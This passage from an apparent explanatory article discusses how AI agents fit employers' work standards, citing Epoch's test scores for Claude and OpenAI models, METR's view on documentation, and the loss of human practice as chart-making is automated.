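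If Epoch's two rounds of tests are comparable, the leading Claude model's score rose from 65% to 82% within a few weeks, while OpenAI's stayed at 65% even though its new version does better on benchmarks. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily fit an employer's standards better.

The standards could also change to suit agents. METR raises the possibility that tidy documentation and readable code will matter less once AI does most of the maintenance, since agents read quickly and remember a lot. It considers this somewhat unlikely because large projects seem to need both, whoever works on them. If that did happen, some of the maintainers' objections would no longer apply, even though no model had learned to meet them.

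Even a better model cannot recover a fact that left no trace and that nobody will tell it, such as a promise made to a customer by telephone. It might infer that such promises exist and ask about them more often, but it would still need someone who remembers. Such people could become harder to find as agents take over more of the work. Epoch dropped a basic chart task from its tests because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. Somebody there still has to recognize unacceptable charts, but will get less practice at making charts.
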